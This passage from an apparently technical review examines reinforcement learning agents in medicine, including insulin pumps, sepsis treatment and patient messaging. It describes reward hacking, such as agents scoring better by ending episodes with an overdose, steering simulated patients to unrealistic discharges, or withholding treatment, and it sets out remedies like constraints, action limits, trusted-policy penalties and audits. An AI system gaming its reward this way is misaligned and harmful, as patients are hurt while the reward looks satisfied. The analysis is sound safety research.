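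### When ending early scores best

Suppose an insulin agent trains in a simulator where it loses 1 point for each step with glucose out of range. If glucose reaches a life-threatening level, the agent loses 100 points and the episode ends. For a badly controlled patient who would be out of range for all of the remaining 200 steps, or nearly 17 hours, the agent would lose 200 points by continuing treatment but only 100 by giving an overdose that ends the episode. If a patient has fewer than 100 out-of-range steps ahead, the agent scores better by continuing. It would therefore treat most patients normally and harm only those with the worst control, who may be too few to affect the average much.

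The discount factor alone can determine whether the agent ends the episode. At 0.99, the penalties over the 200 steps add up to $(1-0.99^{200})/(1-0.99)$, or about 87, and the agent continues. At 0.999 they add up to about 181, and the agent ends the episode. A team that raises the discount factor to suit a shorter time step could therefore create the problem without changing the reward. To prevent this at any episode length, the penalty for ending has to exceed the total penalty for the remaining steps, which is at most the largest penalty per step divided by $1-\gamma$. In this example that limit is 100 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999.

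A false ending can also come from the way a team prepares its data. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the 2018 AI Clinician, a sepsis agent that learned from a model of how patients move between states. Its records covered at most 20 four-hour steps. For patients still in intensive care at the cut-off, the data preparation added a final jump to "survived 90 days" or "died within 90 days". The model could not represent that these jumps happen only at step 20, so it predicted that patients could suddenly jump to one of these outcomes at any point in their stay.

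Some of the resulting paths don't occur in real hospitals. In the simulated stays that ended in discharge and survival, 52.8 per cent of patients were still on vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) at the end, compared with 4.9 per cent in the records. Doctors normally wean patients off these drugs and observe them for a while before discharge. The agent could collect its 100 points for survival by steering patients towards these unrealistic discharges, and a reviewer could not have detected the problem from the reward formula alone.

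Nobody can list every harmful way to earn the reward, but a team can test the ones it suspects by writing deliberately bad policies and scoring them in the simulator. Such policies might give no insulin, always give the maximum dose, or end the episode as fast as possible. If one of them outscores an ordinary controller, the reward favors harmful behavior. This test requires no training, so the team can run it before it has an agent.

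### Two glucose experiments with opposite goals

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was one of the early systematic studies of reward hacking. In one of its tasks, an agent chose insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes, the agent received the past four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and chose the next dose. Its proxy reward measured health risk but left out the cost of treatment. The true reward was the expected cost of treatment, counting \$1,350 for an emergency visit and \$0.32 for a unit of insulin.

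Agents trained with larger neural networks reduced the risk of low glucose more than those with smaller networks, but they used more insulin, and the treatment cost more overall. At those prices, one emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, or three months' supply for someone who uses 45 units a day. The agents with larger networks must therefore have used more than 4,200 extra units for each visit they prevented.

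The true reward fell gradually in the glucose task, but in four of the nine pairs of rewards that Pan and colleagues tested, it fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size. For instance, one agent controlled cars joining a motorway and was rewarded for average speed. Small networks let each car merge, but larger ones stopped it on the slip road, because the many cars already on the motorway then didn't have to slow down. Testing a small version of an agent may therefore not reveal what a larger version will do.

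*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used the same glucose simulator with the goals reversed. The proxy favoured cheap insulin treatment, and the true reward was health risk. An agent trained on the proxy alone produced more than eight times the total health risk of a policy that imitated a conventional controller.

An agent that lowers health risk at greater expense is therefore a reward hacker in one paper and close to ideal in the other. (The summary table in the earlier paper even gives the objective as minimising health risk, which contradicts its text.) Pan and colleagues have a point that cost matters to patients who pay for their own insulin, since some of them ration it. But a true reward that counts only costs treats a severe low as no worse than the bill for the emergency visit, and most people would pay far more than that to avoid one. Laidlaw and colleagues'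 true reward leaves out affordability altogether. Whether an agent hacks its reward depends on what someone has chosen as the real goal, so a claim that it doesn't means little until the developer says what the goal is and who chose it.

### Constraints on the total harm

One remedy is to take the worst harms out of the reward and set a limit on them. The agent then solves a constrained problem:

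$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here $c_t$ measures the harm at step $t$, for example 1 for each reading below 54 and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is the largest acceptable total. A common way to solve this gives the harm a price $\lambda$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t (r_t - \lambda c_t)\Big] + \lambda d$$

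The algorithm raises $\lambda$ while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers $\lambda$ while the policy is below it. The designer no longer has to guess a weight and can state the limit in units a clinician understands.

If the algorithm finds the exact solution, the expected harm stays within the limit no matter how much reward the agent could gain by exceeding it. In practice, training finds an approximate solution, and the agent can exceed the limit many times while it learns.

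The limit also applies to an average. If it allows 1 per cent of readings to be low, a policy satisfies it when 99 patients have no low readings and the hundredth is low all the time. The agent can also still meet the limit by ending episodes early, because a patient whose episode has ended produces no more low readings, so ending the episode needs its own limit. A limit on low glucose also doesn't stop an agent that saves money by giving too little insulin, since that agent would meet it easily. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only move the difficulty from designing the reward to choosing the constraints. That seems a little harsh, since "no more than 1 per cent of readings below 54" is much easier to discuss than a weight of 37, but someone still has to think of the harm before setting a limit on it.

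### Limits that block an action

A constraint on totals influences what the agent learns. An action limit works at the moment of the decision, by removing unsafe actions before the agent chooses:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s_t)} Q(s_t, a)$$

The set $A_{\text{safe}}(s_t)$ contains the actions that a fixed rule permits in the current state. One such rule is the pump rule that stops insulin when glucose is low and falling. This is a firmer safeguard than any of the other remedies because, if the reading is correct and the software works, the blocked dose never reaches the patient, whatever the agent has learned.

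However, the rule judges one action at a time, and permitted actions can add up to harm. A dose that may rise by 0.2 units per step can rise by 0.8 units in four steps, so the rule should also limit the total over several hours. Designers also tend to think of overdoses and forget omissions. Only a minimum dose or an alert for persistently high glucose would catch the cheap-insulin agent, which would satisfy any maximum-dose limit.

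The agent should train with the limits in place. Otherwise it learns action values as if it could take actions that the rule will block, and its plans go wrong whenever that happens. The team should also count how often the rule steps in. If the agent chooses too high a dose at every step and the rule cuts each one to the maximum, then the rule is setting every dose, which it wasn't designed to do.

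### Staying close to a trusted policy

A proxy reward usually works well for the kind of care its designer had in mind. Lower insulin treatment costs can correlate with better health while a sensible controller sets the doses, and stop doing so only when an agent minimizes cost. Laidlaw and colleagues base their definition of reward hacking on this correlation. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under some trusted policy, and hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy.

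The definition leads to a guarantee. Let $\rho$ be that correlation, and let $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ be the new policy's gains in average reward over the trusted one, each in standard deviations of the reward under the trusted policy. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The term $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions. Each state and action has a ratio, which is the new policy's share of time there divided by the trusted policy's share. Averaging these ratios, weighted by the new policy's share of time, and then subtracting 1 gives $\chi^2$.

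Suppose glucose is high 10 per cent of the time under the trusted policy and 20 per cent under the new one, with everything else in the same proportions. Then $\chi^2$ is 0.11, and with a correlation of 0.6, the new policy is certain to be an improvement if its proxy reward rises by more than 0.27 standard deviations. If glucose were high 90 per cent of the time under the new policy, $\chi^2$ would be 7.1 and the proxy reward would have to rise by more than 2.1 standard deviations. In training, the agent therefore maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

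Many methods instead compare the two policies' actions, state by state. A pump that gives slightly less insulin at every step looks close to the trusted policy on that measure, but the small differences add up and glucose drifts far out of range. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that commonly used penalties on differences between actions cannot guarantee an improvement, and their glucose results agree. The scores are medians of five training runs, and scores closer to zero are healthier.

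| How the agent trained | Health score (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Proxy alone | −599.0 |
| Proxy, with actions kept close | −74.8 |
| The trusted policy itself | −72.6 |
| Proxy, with time in each state and action kept close | −47.6 |
| True reward | −43.4 |

Keeping the agent's time distribution close to that of the trusted policy recovered about 86 per cent of the possible improvement over that policy, although the agent never received the true reward. Constraining its actions instead prevented the disaster but brought no improvement. The safety term in PAINT, the system in which patients sketch their own reward, has a similar weakness because it compares doses.

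The best result depends on information that a real project would lack. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and report the one with the highest true reward, which nobody can calculate in practice. Their formula for the right strength needs the correlation $\rho$, which depends on the true reward too. The guarantee also fails if the new policy reaches states that the trusted policy never visits, because the correlation doesn't cover those states.

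*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains the agent against the worst true reward that would still have the assumed correlation with the proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng consider the earlier guarantee weak and report better worst-case results in five test environments. Their formula gives a tighter bound on the gain, but algebra shows that both bounds are positive exactly when $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ exceeds $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$, so the newer bound certifies no policy that the older one does not. The newer bound also still requires a value for the correlation.

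A trusted policy can also help detect bad policies after training. Pan and colleagues tried this by measuring how far a policy's actions differed from those of a trusted one. Each of the three detectors they report results for performed close to chance or worse on at least one of five tasks, and none of the tasks involved glucose. Such a detector is worth having as an extra check, but the lack of an alarm is weak evidence that a policy is safe.

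### Repairing the reward from comparisons

Designers usually find a harmful path by watching the trained agent, and then edit the reward and train again. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate this cycle. Their method keeps the designer's proxy and learns a correction $g$ to add to it:

$$\hat{r}(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

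In each round, an agent trains on the current reward. A judge then compares its trajectories with those of a reference policy and picks the better one in each pair. From these choices, a neural network learns how to correct the reward for the next round.

Suppose the cheap-insulin agent leaves glucose at 300 for days, and the proxy ranks its trajectory above the reference policy's, but the judge prefers the reference policy's. Either raising the reward of the better trajectory or lowering the reward of the worse one would correct the ranking. The method is biased towards lowering, because designers more often overlook a harmful way to earn reward than a good one. It is also designed to leave the reward unchanged wherever the proxy's rankings already match the judge's, so that one correction doesn't damage parts that worked.

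Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that the policy does at least as well as the reference policy once it stops changing between rounds. The proof assumes that the judge never makes a mistake, rates each trajectory by how far its actions fall short of the best ones, and compares every pair of trajectories. In their glucose experiment, with health as the true goal and low cost as the proxy, the repaired reward produced a policy that did better than the reference policy and those from every competing method.

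A program, rather than a clinician, generated the answers from the true reward, with some random error. Each glucose trajectory contained 5,760 decisions, which is 20 days at five-minute steps. A human judge would have to compare two such records and give a single answer, which wouldn't show which decisions were wrong. When the researchers trained glucose agents on the repaired reward for longer than they had during the repair, performance eventually got worse, probably because the reward still allowed a harmful strategy that the shorter training had not found. A repaired reward is therefore safest with a fixed amount of training, and any longer training needs new comparisons.

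### Starting from the hazard

All these methods work better when someone has already identified the harm. In a hazard analysis, engineers and clinicians ask how each action the system can perform could hurt a patient if done too much, too little, too late or too suddenly. They then trace each possible harm to a cause in the design. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020) did this for one hazard.

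The team began with vasopressors and left intravenous fluid aside because it acts over hours. The blood concentration of noradrenaline, a common vasopressor, halves within minutes. If the dose falls suddenly, blood pressure can collapse, and if it jumps, blood pressure can rise too far or the heart's rhythm can become irregular. Clinicians therefore change the dose gradually.

Jia and colleagues then trained an agent with an existing method and looked for the hazard in its recommendations for 2,160 test patients. The agent chose among five dose levels, and the largest change it could make in one step was between zero and 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Doctors usually consider anything above 0.5 a high dose. The agent recommended a change this large at least once for 35 per cent of patients, whereas clinicians had made one for 2.6 per cent. The agent's reward covered survival, organ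 failure and a blood marker, but not the speed of dose changes.

The team included the change from the previous dose in the state and added a penalty to the training objective for any change above 0.75.

| | Patients with at least one largest jump | Time on the drug | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.6% | 15% | 7.16 |
| First agent | 35% | 38% | 10.9 |
| Redesigned agent | 7.9% | 24% | 8.07 |

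The redesign removed more than three quarters of the jumps and about three quarters of the first agent's estimated advantage over clinicians. A team that chose by estimated value would therefore have picked the first agent, which was more dangerous. Its advantage may not have been real, since the estimate came from a model fitted to records in which clinicians rarely treated patients as that agent did.

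An agent could avoid the penalty by raising the dose in two steps. It could go from zero to the lowest nonzero level, 0.04, and then to the highest, 0.786, because the second rise, 0.746, is just under the threshold. The count of largest jumps would not include this rise. It's also unclear how much the penalty helped. As written in the paper, it depends only on the dose the agent ranks first. Training adjusts the network in tiny steps that hardly ever change that ranking, so the penalty would give it almost no guidance. The extra information in the state may account for most of the improvement, but the team did not test the two changes separately.

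A limit on the size of each dose change would have prevented all the jumps. But clinicians made such a jump for 57 patients, which suggests that it is sometimes right, perhaps in an emergency, so the system should refer these decisions to a doctor instead of ruling them out. Choudhary and colleagues list abrupt dose changes among the limitations of their sepsis environment, where agents also choose actions from the current state alone. *Safety-driven design of machine learning for sepsis treatment* (Burden, Jia and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up to the York and Bradford study, starts the analysis earlier, with a model of the clinical workflow that the agent would join.

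### Reading individual trajectories with a clinician

Hazard analysis finds the harms that people can think of in advance. Finding the others requires looking at what the agent does. Ji and colleagues pick a small number of patients, use the model to simulate how each would fare under the agent's policy, and have a clinician compare the simulation with the patient's medical notes. They look for states in which the agent recommends much more aggressive treatment than clinicians give, and for patients whose predicted outcome is far better than their real one.

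The first rule identified a woman recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Her doctors had stopped or greatly reduced the fluid and vasopressors and were gently removing excess fluid. The agent recommended restarting both, with 848 millilitres of fluid over four hours, whereas clinicians most often gave 30. According to the notes, an X-ray had already suggested fluid in her lungs, which this treatment would probably have made worse.

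The cause was a small sample, the problem that Choudhary and colleagues tried to limit by excluding rarely used actions. Only six patients in that state had received the treatment the agent recommended, and all six survived, which could easily be luck. Of the 161 who received the usual treatment, 13 died. Ji and colleagues then looked at the 100 states in which clinicians had most rarely chosen the agent's action. Those states had an average of 6.4 observations of the agent's action, compared with 154.5 of the usual treatment. In 99 of these states clinicians usually gave no vasopressor, but the agent recommended one in 87.

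The second rule selected a man with advanced lung cancer. All five simulations ended with him alive after 90 days, and in two of them his stay lasted only four hours. In reality he, his family and his doctors had decided against further aggressive treatment, and he died. The state did not include his cancer, and changing only his fluids and vasopressors was unlikely to save him. The researchers discovered the false endings because the stays in his and the woman's simulations were implausibly short.

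Two patients prove little, and a clinician who looks for faults in extreme cases will find some. The method works because Ji and colleagues followed each suspicion with a count across the whole dataset. Their rules flag only too much treatment and too much optimism, so they would miss an agent that gives everyone slightly too little insulin. For a home system, the clinician should also review cases of unusually light treatment and the trajectories with the highest total reward, where harmful behavior is most likely to appear.

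### Changing one reading at a time

The case of the man with lung cancer suggests another problem. When a patient moves to comfort care, doctors withdraw treatment while the readings get worse. An agent trained on such records can learn to treat patients less as they get worse. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) calls this toxic mimicry. The usual measures don't reveal it because an agent scores better on them when its behavior matches the records.

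Their audit changes a patient's readings and checks whether the recommended dose moves in the direction that treatment guidelines require. Lactate, for example, builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, so a sepsis patient with rising lactate generally needs more support. One of the two agents they audited lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose, while the other responded consistently with the guidelines. The second agent differed from the first in several ways, including a method for blocking actions and one for giving some records more weight, so the comparison doesn't show which difference prevented the error.

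The same audit works for an insulin pump, without a simulator or a patient. If glucose rises from 150 to 250 and nothing else changes, the dose should go up, but an agent that has learned to save insulin may barely raise it. If the amount of insulin still working doubles, the dose should go down. The tester should repeat each change across many different patient profiles and at several sizes, because a policy can respond correctly around 150 and wrongly around 300.

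Some combinations of readings never occur in real patients, such as very high lactate with every other sign normal. The agent's response to them means little, so it is better to change readings together if they normally move together. The audit checks only the direction of the agent's response, so an agent that doubles the dose when it should increase it by 10% would pass. The tester also needs to set an acceptable range for the size of the response.

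## Deciding whether the agent may learn on patients

Reading trajectories and changing one input at a time test the policy only as it is at the time. If the agent keeps learning after release, its policy a month later may be untested. This is uncontrolled learning unless someone has set limits on the changes beforehand. Switching learning off is also risky, because a fixed policy can't adapt as patients change.

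### How learning on patients goes wrong

Exploration exposes patients to actions that the agent rates as worse than its best option. An insulin pump that explored at 5 per cent of its five-minute steps would give about 14 exploratory doses a day, or over 5,000 a year. If one in 10,000 of these doses led to a severe low, each wearer would have an extra severe low roughly every two years, and a thousand wearers would have more than 500 a year. Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation*, identify two typical errors of learning controllers as overdosing before meals and stacking corrections (giving a second correcting dose while the first is still working).

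Updates cause a different problem because they change the agent's behaviour after someone has checked it. In a neural network, an update based on morning readings can also change the doses at night. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, point out that a team can examine a fixed policy before release but can validate an online algorithm only after the trial. During the trial, the team can detect malfunctions but can't tell whether the agent is learning the right things.

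The agent's actions also determine what data it gets, so a mistake can keep it from collecting the data that would correct it. Suppose 60 per cent of patients brush their teeth after a prompt and 50 per cent without one. An agent that sends five prompts has a 32 per cent chance of seeing two successes or fewer. It then estimates the success rate at 40 per cent at most, and if it always takes the action that looks best, it stops sending prompts. With no new prompts, the estimate never changes. If the agent instead overrates prompts, it keeps sending them, and the results correct its estimate. Without intervention, an agent that chooses actions this way therefore tends to abandon effective ones too early.

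If nurses record a deterioration mainly when an alert makes them look, an agent that sends fewer alerts will earn a higher reward because its data will contain fewer deteriorations.

### What a fixed policy misses

The argument for online learning is strongest for patients at home, who differ from one another and whose circumstances change. *The Potential Impact of Intelligent Systems for Mobile Health Self-Management Support* simulated text messages to people who skip their medication. Some simulated patients forgot their pills, others worried about side effects, and a message worked only if it matched the patient's reason. Learning agents raised adherence by 5 to 14 percentage points compared with existing approaches. They could also adjust when a patient's reason changed, and detect when too many messages were wearing patients out. The simulation favours agents that learn to match messages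 to patients, because it assumes that only matching messages work, so the size of the gain means little. But the study does identify a limitation of fixed policies, which cannot detect when a patient who used to forget starts to worry about side effects.

The team can keep up with change at less risk by retraining the agent offline every few months, testing each version and then releasing it as a fixed policy. This works if patients change slowly compared with the release cycle and if the records contain the actions the agent needs to learn about. Online learning has a clear advantage when nobody has tried the actions before, as with a new messaging service or a new kind of monitoring.

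### A monitoring service that learns as it runs

Tamizholi and colleagues designed their algorithm for the second of these cases. It uses the threshold model described earlier. While the service runs, the agent estimates the chance of improvement and the burden under ordinary and under intensive monitoring.

Learning proceeds in epochs, periods of perhaps ten days or a month in which the threshold stays the same for everyone. At the start of each epoch, the agent updates its estimates. For monitoring of type $a$, the estimated chance of improvement is

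$$\hat{\lambda}_a = \frac{n_0\,\lambda_{a,p} + N_a^{+}}{n_0 + N_a}$$

where $N_a$ is the number of time steps observed under that monitoring and $N_a^{+}$ is the number in which health improved. The starting estimate is $\lambda_{a,p}$, and its strength, $n_0$, is the number of imaginary observations behind it. If the starting estimate is 0.6 and health improves in only 3 of the first 10 real steps, the new estimate is 0.45 at a strength of 10 but still 0.597 at a strength of 1,000. The agent estimates the burden of monitoring in the same way.

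The starting estimates are deliberately cautious. They make intensive monitoring look more effective and less burdensome than it probably is, so the service begins by watching too many patients closely. Real data then gradually lower the threshold.

Next, the agent solves the Bellman equation with the current estimates to get a threshold. It explores only if that threshold is extreme, and otherwise uses it unchanged. In the simulations, which have 20 health levels above critical, a threshold below 4 would leave almost nobody under intensive monitoring and give the agent very little data about it. The agent therefore raises such a threshold to 4 with some probability, and lowers one above 17 to 17 with the same probability. This probability is 95 per cent in the first epoch, 44 per cent in the tenth and 20 per cent in the hundredth.

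Exploring this way is much gentler than trying random actions on individual patients. Between 4 and 17 the agent doesn't deliberately explore, because patients on either side of the threshold already supply data on both kinds of monitoring. Any change applies at a health level that a clinician can name, and clinicians can read the whole policy as one number.

### How often the threshold fell too low

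Tamizholi and colleagues ran the algorithm 100 times at each of five strengths. The best threshold was 12, and the first threshold, based on the cautious estimates, was 16. The table shows the number of runs in which the deployed threshold fell below a given level in at least one epoch.

| Strength of starting estimates | Below 12 (the best) | Below 11 | Below 10 | Below 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
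| 10 | 82 | 38 | 8 | 0 |
| 100 | 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Solving the model with the same settings shows how much permanently keeping a threshold that is too low would raise the expected cost for a patient at level 12. A threshold of 11 raises it by 3 per cent, 10 by 15 per cent and 9 by 40 per cent. With strong starting estimates, the rare errors were therefore also nearly harmless. With a strength of 10, more than a third of the runs had an epoch with a threshold of 10 or lower. The last column is less reassuring than it looks, because a permanent threshold of 4 would make the expected cost nearly eight times as high.

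No failures in 100 runs is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. A theorem in the paper covers the remaining doubt, under certain conditions. The deployed threshold never falls below the best one, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

$$n_0 \ge \frac{\sigma^2 \log(4/\delta)}{2\varepsilon(\Delta + \varepsilon)}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in the observations, $\Delta$ is how far each starting estimate errs on the cautious side, and $\varepsilon$ is how far the estimates can go past the true values without changing the best threshold. If we count only the noise in the improvement chances and take $\Delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the required strength is about 900. The chance of failure enters only through a logarithm, so making it much smaller requires only a moderately larger strength.

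Strong starting estimates slow learning. At a strength of 1,000, the agent starts with 1,000 imaginary observations of each kind of monitoring, and each simulated epoch adds 75 real ones in total. Real data can't outweigh the starting estimates for both kinds until the 27th epoch, which would be more than two years if epochs last a month. A larger service would get there much sooner. Meanwhile, some patients get closer monitoring than they need. Tamizholi and colleagues found that the threshold usually gets close to the best one well before the estimates settle, which shortens the delay.

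### What the guarantee depends on

The theorem requires every starting estimate to be wrong in the cautious direction, so someone has to know whether each one is too high or too low. If the service initially underrates intensive monitoring, a high strength does harm by keeping the threshold too low for longer.

A more awkward assumption is that each kind of monitoring gives patients the same chance of improvement at every health level. The gentle exploration depends on this because the agent learns about intensive monitoring only from sicker patients and about ordinary monitoring only from healthier ones. Suppose instead that sicker patients have a 0.3 chance of improvement under ordinary monitoring and 0.5 under intensive monitoring, while healthier patients have chances of 0.5 and 0.7. Intensive monitoring adds 0.2 for everyone, but the agent observes 0.5 under both kinds and estimates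 that intensive monitoring has no benefit. It then lowers the threshold, and the error begins to appear in the data only after sicker patients have gone without close monitoring for a while.

The model also assumes the health level is known. In practice, closer monitoring finds more problems, so patients under intensive monitoring may seem to get worse more often, which again lowers the threshold.

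The algorithm gives old data the same weight as new data, which weakens the argument that online learning keeps up with change. If the chance of improvement has been 0.55 for 10,000 observations and then drops to 0.35, the estimate takes another 10,000 observations to fall to 0.45, halfway to the new value. A service could count only recent data, but its estimates would be noisier and the theorem would no longer apply as it stands.

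Tamizholi and colleagues acknowledge that separate estimates for each health level are practical only when there are few levels. They used no patient data and say the next step is to test the design on it. Their results support the design for a service whose patients behave like the model, but nobody has yet shown that any real patients behave that way.

### Oralytics, a toothbrush that learned on its users

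Several agents have learned during trials with people, mostly by choosing messages. The walking app HeartSteps decides at five fixed times a day whether to send a suggestion. *Reinforcement Learning to Send Reminders at Right Moments in Smartphone Exercise Application* (Wang, Sporrel and colleagues, 2021) describes an exercise app limited to 14 reminders a week because its developers worried that five interactions a day could drive people away. They also trained its policy beforehand on about 440,000 recorded runs by more than 10,000 people, to spare users its early mistakes.

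Only seven people completed the study, which included one week of reminders. Two thirds of that week's exercise took place within five hours of a reminder. But two reminders a day can cover ten hours, so a lot of the exercise would have fallen within those hours by chance.

Oralytics, which uses the same kind of reward model as HeartSteps, is much better documented. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each received an app and a toothbrush with sensors. Twice a day for 70 days, an hour before the patient's usual brushing time, the agent decided whether to send a prompt. The state included the time of day, recent brushing, the share of recent prompts sent, and whether the patient had opened the app the day before. The reward was brushing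 quality minus a penalty for prompting patients who had already received many prompts.

The agent is a bandit, so it estimates only the reward of the present decision, and the penalty serves as a proxy for later effects. For each state, it keeps a range of plausible values for the benefit of a prompt, and it is more likely to send one when more of that range lies above zero. The designers kept the probability of sending a prompt away from 0 and 1 so that the agent keeps trying both options and an unlucky start can't permanently rule one out.

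Starting estimates were hard to get. According to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022), the team had data from 32 people who had used an earlier version for 28 days, but none of them had received any messages, so the team could estimate how people brush but not how a prompt affects their brushing.

Every Sunday, the agent used everyone's data to update a single shared model, because each person's data were noisy. One participant's brushing time varied with a standard deviation of about 62 seconds, partly because nearly half of all sessions didn't happen. With 70 prompts and 70 occasions without one, an estimate of a prompt's benefit from one person's data would have a standard error of about 10 seconds. Pooling all 72 participants with usable data reduces the standard error to a little over 1 second.

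In simulations built from the trial data, though, pooling raised average brushing time only from 69.4 to 69.7 seconds compared with learning separately for each person. Trella and colleagues conclude that pooling was worthwhile, but the 0.3-second gain, while real in the simulation, is far too small to matter for dental health. The gain may be small because prompts had little effect on brushing under either method.

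### Telling learning from luck

An agent's estimates drift even when there is nothing to learn, so a rising estimate is weak evidence of learning. To test for this, Trella and colleagues reran the trial 500 times in a simulation where prompts had no effect in a chosen state. If the real agent's estimate drifted no further than in these reruns, its apparent learning was probably due to chance.

The paper examines 16 states in this way and discusses three. The agent had learned that a prompt helps in the evening when someone has been brushing poorly, has received few prompts and hasn't opened the app. It had also learned that a prompt is useless in the morning for someone who already brushes well and has received many. For poor brushers in the morning who had received many prompts, the agent's estimate rose in much the same way, but the reruns produced similar rises with no effect present.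 A team that looked only at the chart would have believed all three findings. With 16 states examined, one or two could also pass the test by chance. The paper leaves the question of whether Oralytics improved brushing overall to a separate analysis.

Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024) report the REINFORCE trial in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*. They randomised 60 people with type 2 diabetes and poorly controlled blood glucose, 29 to daily text messages chosen by a reinforcement learning agent and 31 to no messages. Electronic pill bottles recorded when patients took their tablets, and the agent's reward was the share of the day's doses taken. The agent chose whether a message should, for example, stress the benefits of treatment, mention loved ones or report how many days the patient had taken the medication that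 week. The researchers had written 128 messages in advance, so the agent could send only messages that a person had already read.

Over six months, patients who received messages took 74.3 per cent of their doses and those who did not took 67.7 per cent, a difference of 6.6 percentage points. Adjusting for differences between the groups at the start roughly doubled the effect to 13.6 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.7 to 27.1. Comparing the raw averages would give an interval of roughly −9 to 22. The evidence that the messages worked is fairly weak, because there were only 60 patients and they varied far more than the researchers had planned for.

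Evidence that learning helped is weaker still, because the control group received no messages. Lauffenburger and colleagues point to the agent's changing choices and to its growing ability to explain adherence from the content of messages. But the agent chose who got which message. Patients took 91 per cent of their doses on days when the message reported their recent record, compared with about 76 per cent for most other kinds, but the agent may have sent such messages to people who were already taking their tablets. In a later trial, described in Veeva's listing *refinement and adaption of reinforcement learning to personalize behavioral messaging*, the control group also gets up to one message a day, but an untailored one, so the comparison can show whether learning helped.

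### Learning with insulin

Jafar, Kobayati and colleagues (2024) applied online learning to a more dangerous action, dosing insulin for high-fat meals and exercise in people with type 1 diabetes. Meals followed by exercise are hard to dose for because the exercise draws glucose into the muscles while the meal adds it to the blood.

The trial's registration, as listed by Syfrah, describes a single group of participants who wore a glucose sensor and injected their own insulin for four months. Before a meal, they entered their glucose, the carbohydrates, whether the meal was high in fat, and any exercise they planned to do afterwards, and an app calculated the dose. The app's dosing parameters changed once a week.

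This arrangement removes much of the risk of a pump that learns every five minutes. Each person's dosing rule can be updated about 17 times in four months and stays fixed between updates, so patients can get used to it and a clinician can read it. The patient still decides whether to inject the dose. The weakness is the lack of a control group, since people may improve because they wear a sensor and record their meals. The review *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes* still treats learned meal doses as an emerging research tool.

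In another small insulin trial, the agent did most of its learning before any patient used it. The agent in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* learned from a model of patients, then was tested in simulation and in a blinded review by doctors. In the 16 patients who then used it, average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, with no severe hypoglycaemia. This trial also had no control group.

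### Why a poor dose needs stricter rules than a poor message

When the Oralytics software couldn't compute a schedule, it sent each prompt with 50% probability. This is a sensible fallback for prompts, since either choice is acceptable and random choices produce useful data, but it would be unacceptable to choose between two insulin doses this way.

A person can ignore a bad message, and its effects fade, but a bad dose can't be taken back and keeps working for hours, during which the agent may add to it. Sending no message is a safe default, but giving no insulin isn't, because someone with type 1 diabetes becomes dangerously ill without it. Deliu, Williams and Chakraborty (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Modern Biostatistics*, describe a similar divide in existing practice. Treatment rules usually change at an appointment, under a clinician's guidance, whereas phone-based programmes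 may make hundreds or thousands of decisions by themselves.

Messages can also cause harm, however. A reminder to take a tablet that the patient has already taken could lead to a double dose. The REINFORCE agent received data on whether the patient had taken the day's medication. Withholding an alert can be as dangerous as giving a wrong dose. The rules should therefore depend on the worst plausible result of an action rather than its type.

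*Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into a design for chronic care. Its agent may schedule visits and contact patients by itself, but a supervising layer passes risky or uncertain decisions to a clinician. If a patient with high blood pressure has made no progress after eight weeks, the agent increases its outreach and makes a higher-priority referral to a clinician, who chooses the treatment. The researchers work for a company in this field and have tested the framework only in simulation.

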